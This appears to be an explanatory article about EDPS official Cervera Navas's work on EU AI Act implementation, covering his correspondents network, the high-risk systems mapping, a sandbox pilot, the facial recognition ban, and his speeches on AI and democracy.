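Cervera Navas was working on AI before the EU had finished writing its AI Act. The task force that reported to him from July 2023 had to ensure that the use of AI respected data protection law, according to the EDPS press statement. The Parliament and the Council agreed on the main points of the Act in December 2023, and his first documented step to prepare the EU institutions for it came in May 2024.

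### The plan of May 2024

On 14 May 2024 he met the Secretaries-General of the other EU institutions at a meeting he had called on his own initiative. He warned them about the uses of AI that the AI Act would ban, according to Parisini, a policy officer in the EDPS's AI unit. They told him they were already setting up AI boards, task forces and discussion groups.

The Council adopted the Act a week later, on 21 May. The next day, in an EDPS blog post titled *It's hatched*, Cervera Navas presented a plan in three parts: governance, risk management and supervision.

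For governance, he proposed a network of "AI correspondents", contacts in each institution for questions about the Act. He wanted the network to include lawyers, AI specialists and experts in human rights, ethics, intellectual property and risk, partly to limit bias. The part on risk management was mostly suggestions, such as common checklists and guidelines. He also expected outside suppliers to show that their tools complied with the Act. For supervision, the EDPS would set up procedures to handle complaints and to stop and punish banned uses.

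He added that the EDPS needed more resources to do all this, and it got some. The AI unit started in October 2024 and, according to Parisini's slides, had seven posts in the 2025 budget plus the equivalent of three full-time staff from elsewhere in the EDPS. The EDPS plan of March 2026 still lists resources among the main difficulties.

### The AI correspondents

The network held a preparatory meeting in September 2024 and its first full meeting on 27 January 2025. According to the EDPS's *Blog*, more than 100 people attended the second on 7 October 2025, either in Brussels or online. In May 2026, Cervera Navas said the network had 100 members, which is slightly more than one for each of the roughly 80 institutions.

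The correspondents exchange experience, and the EDPS hopes to hear from them early about new risks. Parisini also suggested that the institutions could use the network to buy AI tools jointly, on standard terms. This might help small agencies most, because an agency with 50 staff can hardly persuade a large software company to change its contract, but might succeed together with dozens of other institutions.

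The AI Act does not mention correspondents, so institutions appoint them voluntarily. This made the network quick to set up but also makes it weaker. An institution needs the EDPS's consent to dismiss its data protection officer, who checks its handling of personal data from the inside. An AI correspondent has no such protection and may hesitate to tell the EDPS about a doubtful system that their director wants to keep.

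### The mapping

Cervera Navas also wrote to the institutions asking for an informal overview of any banned practices and high-risk systems. The EDPS published the resulting *High-Risk AI Systems Mapping Report in European Institutions, Agencies and Bodies* on 4 December 2025. The EDPS's *Newsletter 117*, from around that time, names Thomas Zerdick as Acting Secretary-General, so Cervera Navas may have been absent when the report came out. EU Law Live's *EDPS published first mapping of high-risks AI systems in European institutions* describes the exercise as one of the first by a market surveillance authority under the Act.

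The institutions reported more than 100 AI systems in use or under development. The high-risk uses were concentrated in recruitment and employment, and in "freedom, security and justice", the EU's term for matters such as policing, borders and asylum. More institutions used AI systems than developed them.

Generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, was the most common type overall, but other kinds of machine learning dominated among the potentially high-risk systems (EDPS, 2025). For example, a chatbot that drafts emails is generative but usually not high-risk, whereas a program that only scores job applicants generates no text and may well be high-risk.

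The EDPS calls the report preliminary, and the count is probably too low because participation was voluntary and the institutions described their own systems. In its plan, published less than four months later, the EDPS refers to "hundreds of AI systems" to supervise.

The institutions also reported little profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts some systems in high-risk fields if they pose no significant risk, for example because they only do a narrow clerical task, but it never exempts systems that profile people. An institution that overlooks its own profiling could therefore wrongly conclude that the strict duties don't apply to it.

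Some systems also have more than one possible supervisor. For example, national authorities may supply the data while an EU agency runs the software. The EDPS acknowledges in its plan that such "hybrid" cases need legal clarification.

### The sandbox pilot

In *Safe and Ethical AI*, his blog post for Europe Day in May 2026, Cervera Navas announced that the EDPS's pilot sandbox, a supervised test environment, would cover a job-matching application developed by the Commission. He expected the tool to have a wide impact on candidates for EU jobs. He wrote that the sandbox was launched "earlier this year". The EDPS dates the launch to 2025, when it began testing its procedures, so he probably meant the selection of the first case.

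Job matching is a sensible first case by the EDPS's own criteria. The EDPS gives priority to uses that are common across the institutions, carry higher risks or raise new legal questions, and can teach others something. Every institution recruits, and job-matching systems had already been singled out as a topic in the mapping.

The EDPS wants to use the pilot to find out whether it could run a regulatory sandbox under Article 57 of the AI Act. The pilot is not yet such a sandbox, which could matter to the Commission. A developer in a formal sandbox who follows the supervisor's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act, but the pilot presumably offers no such protection.

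In February 2026, the EDPS (2026) advertised for a data scientist whose duties would include helping to run sandboxes from the middle of the year. In a speech to members of the Parliament on 7 May, the EDPS (2026) still expected the high-risk duties to apply from August. The July amendment gave the Commission 16 more months to prepare the tool. There seems to be no public account yet of the pilot's findings.

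In *Shaping data protection priorities*, a post about a meeting with data protection officers on 18 June 2026, Cervera Navas mentioned a new checklist on human intervention in automated systems. He also said the EDPS would publish updated guidance on managing AI risks that summer. Both come from the technology unit and belong to the EDPS's older role as data protection authority. The checklist is directly relevant to the earlier example of the rejected job applicant, because someone who merely clicks "confirm" has not really reviewed the software's ranking.

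In the autumn, Cervera Navas was on a panel about trustworthy AI at the Apply AI Summit in Brussels. The EDPS website also lists him as a participant in an event on philosophy and AI policy that the authority organised with Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI.

### "Dictatorship of data"

He has warned publicly about AI since at least November 2017, when he gave a speech to the Málaga Academy of Sciences. He feared that large collections of personal data, internet-connected devices and machine learning would together lead to a "dictatorship of data". Machines would make the decisions and judge people by the statistical probability of their doing something, regardless of what they had said or done. His examples were failing to pay a mortgage, falling ill because of a genetic predisposition, and committing a crime.

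He also told a story about a man whose fitness bracelet reveals his high blood pressure. A staff evaluation program puts him on a list of employees likely to have a heart attack, and his employer replaces him with someone younger. The bank learns that he has lost his job and cancels his car loan.

The AI Act later dealt with most of this, but rarely by banning it. Article 5 forbids predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality. Software that assesses people's creditworthiness, sets the price of their health insurance or helps decide on their dismissal is generally classed as high-risk rather than banned. In 2017 he had offered the GDPR as the answer and had not called for a ban either.

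### The red line on biometric identification

In June 2021, the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board gave a joint opinion on the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, in which they called for a ban on AI that recognises people in public places by their faces or other features. "It was an example of a red line where we said, no", Cervera Navas told PYMNTS, a news website about payments, in early 2022. He was sure that the opinion would have "a big influence in the final outcome".

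PYMNTS reported that the final version of the law already reflected the ban and called this a victory for him. The interview is undated, but it refers to the opinion as "last summer", which puts it more than two years before the Act was final. The law that the EU eventually adopted is much narrower than what the two bodies had asked for:

| | Ban sought in 2021 | Article 5 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
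| Whose use? | Anyone's, in any context | Law enforcement only |
| Live or afterwards? | Both | Live only; identifying people later from recordings is high-risk but legal |
| Exceptions | None | Searches for missing people and victims of certain crimes; imminent threats to life and terrorist threats; suspects in listed serious crimes |

Article 5 lets the police scan faces at a railway station to find an abducted child if national law allows it and a court or an independent authority approves. The ban that the EDPS wanted would have prohibited this. Article 5 does not apply to a shopping centre that scans its customers' faces, so the customers have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

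Lawmakers therefore crossed the red line. The Parliament had sided with the EDPS in June 2023, when it voted for a live identification ban without these exceptions, but the member states insisted on them. Cervera Navas had acknowledged in the interview that the EDPS's opinions do not bind lawmakers.

In his May 2024 post, he listed facial recognition and emotion inference among the uses that the Act bans "as we recommended during its drafting". This is only partly right, because the ban on inferring emotions applies only in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety uses.

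### The 2023 lecture

He set out his views on AI most fully on 4 October 2023, in a lecture for the Rafael del Pino Foundation in Madrid. The invited participants, most of them jurists, included a former president of Spain's Constitutional Court. The foundation published the text as *¿Puede la inteligencia artificial representar una amenaza para las instituciones* (2023). He argued that AI can threaten the institutions of a democratic state under the rule of law in three main ways.

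The first is profiling. Algorithms can infer people's religion or political opinions from their taste in music or books. A campaign that knows these things can steer voters or discourage them from taking part. The second is disinformation. Automated accounts spread false messages, and profiling helps adapt them to each reader's emotions. He described an arms race between fake videos and the tools that detect them, for example by looking for unnatural blinking or a missing heartbeat. The third is surveillance by the state. His main example was China, but he also worried about governments with totalitarian tendencies inside the EU.

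Some of this was already EDPS policy. The authority had issued opinions on online manipulation in 2018 and on political advertising in 2022, as well as the joint opinion on the AI Act. Other parts sound like his own views, particularly a passage that has little to do with AI and likens "cancel culture" to the smear campaigns of the Nazis and Stalinists.

Cervera Navas says in the lecture that several international reports demonstrate that misuse of AI is causing democracy to retreat worldwide, including in Spain. A footnote gives two examples: a United Nations report on AI and the right to privacy, and a Stanford study in which AI-written political messages were at least as persuasive as human-written ones. Both give reasons for concern, but as he describes them, neither measures a decline of democracy, in Spain or elsewhere.

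He firmly rejected hostility to technology. He argued that personalised medicine and social care depend on personal data, and that the only problem is that organisations handle it badly. He was just as firm in rejecting the claim that progress requires people to give up their privacy.

APEP's *Los retos de la Inteligencia Artificial para la privacidad* records that in May 2023 he asked industry to commit to ethical AI beyond what the law requires. He later went further than most regulators do in public, arguing that the companies hoping to get rich by "helping humanity" should share the cost of supervising AI with the taxpayer. Supervision would be expensive, he said, but so is aviation safety, and airlines regard that expense as a condition of being in business.

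The comparison is a good one for commercial AI. It would do little for the EDPS itself, which has no companies to charge.

He also said that AI was still far from comparable to human intelligence, although quantum computing might soon change this. Since then, AI systems running on conventional chips have proved famous open conjectures in mathematics, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

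### Pragmatism in 2024, a "big idea" in 2026

The post of May 2024 is more practical in tone, as one would expect now that he had to make a law work. In its best-known line, he warns that "if everything is deemed high risk, there will be paralysis in our actions", but adds that ignoring real risks would also have serious consequences. He presented this as his own view, but Parisini's slides of April 2025 include it almost word for word as part of the EDPS's strategy, so it has since become the authority's position too.

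Its implications are less clear. The AI Act lists the high-risk uses, and neither the EDPS nor an institution can remove one on the grounds that the paperwork is heavy. The exemption in Article 6(3) offers the main room for pragmatism, and the institutions were already relying on it when they answered the mapping.

He also suggested that institutions budget for AI risk as they do for cybersecurity, which he said usually gets 10% of IT investment. He said someone should make a similar calculation for AI, but he did not propose the same percentage.

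Cervera Navas's Europe Day post of May 2026 begins with the Schuman Declaration of 1950, which led to the first of the European Communities. It presents data protection, and then safe and ethical AI, as later European ideas of the same kind. In 2023 he had similarly said he hoped that Europe would export its AI rules as it had exported the GDPR. He pointed to the EDPS's work with UNESCO and the Council of Europe as signs that others share the idea.

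The post doesn't mention that EU lawmakers were working that spring on the amendment that postponed the Act's high-risk duties. He counts those duties among the Act's main achievements. The delay makes Europe a less convincing model for now, though it doesn't prove him wrong.

### Human control

Cervera Navas has spoken about losing control to machines, though mostly in a political sense. In 2017 he described computers that teach one another and grow more intelligent "without human intervention". In the 2023 lecture he said he expected machines that can make autonomous decisions to soon begin governing society alongside people. He ended by saying that everyone is responsible for keeping control of AI, which he compared to the fire that Prometheus stole from the gods.

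In both speeches, the danger he describes comes from governments and companies that misuse AI or leave decisions to it, so his remedies are legal: transparency, accountability, and independent regulators with enough money. Neither speech covers AI systems that evade or resist the people in charge of them.

The IAPP's profile of Cervera Navas lists a 2023 talk on "The Alignment Problem in AI Viewed Through the Lens of European Law" and a 2024 conversation about global approaches to AI safety. The talk's title alone isn't enough to establish what he said about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.
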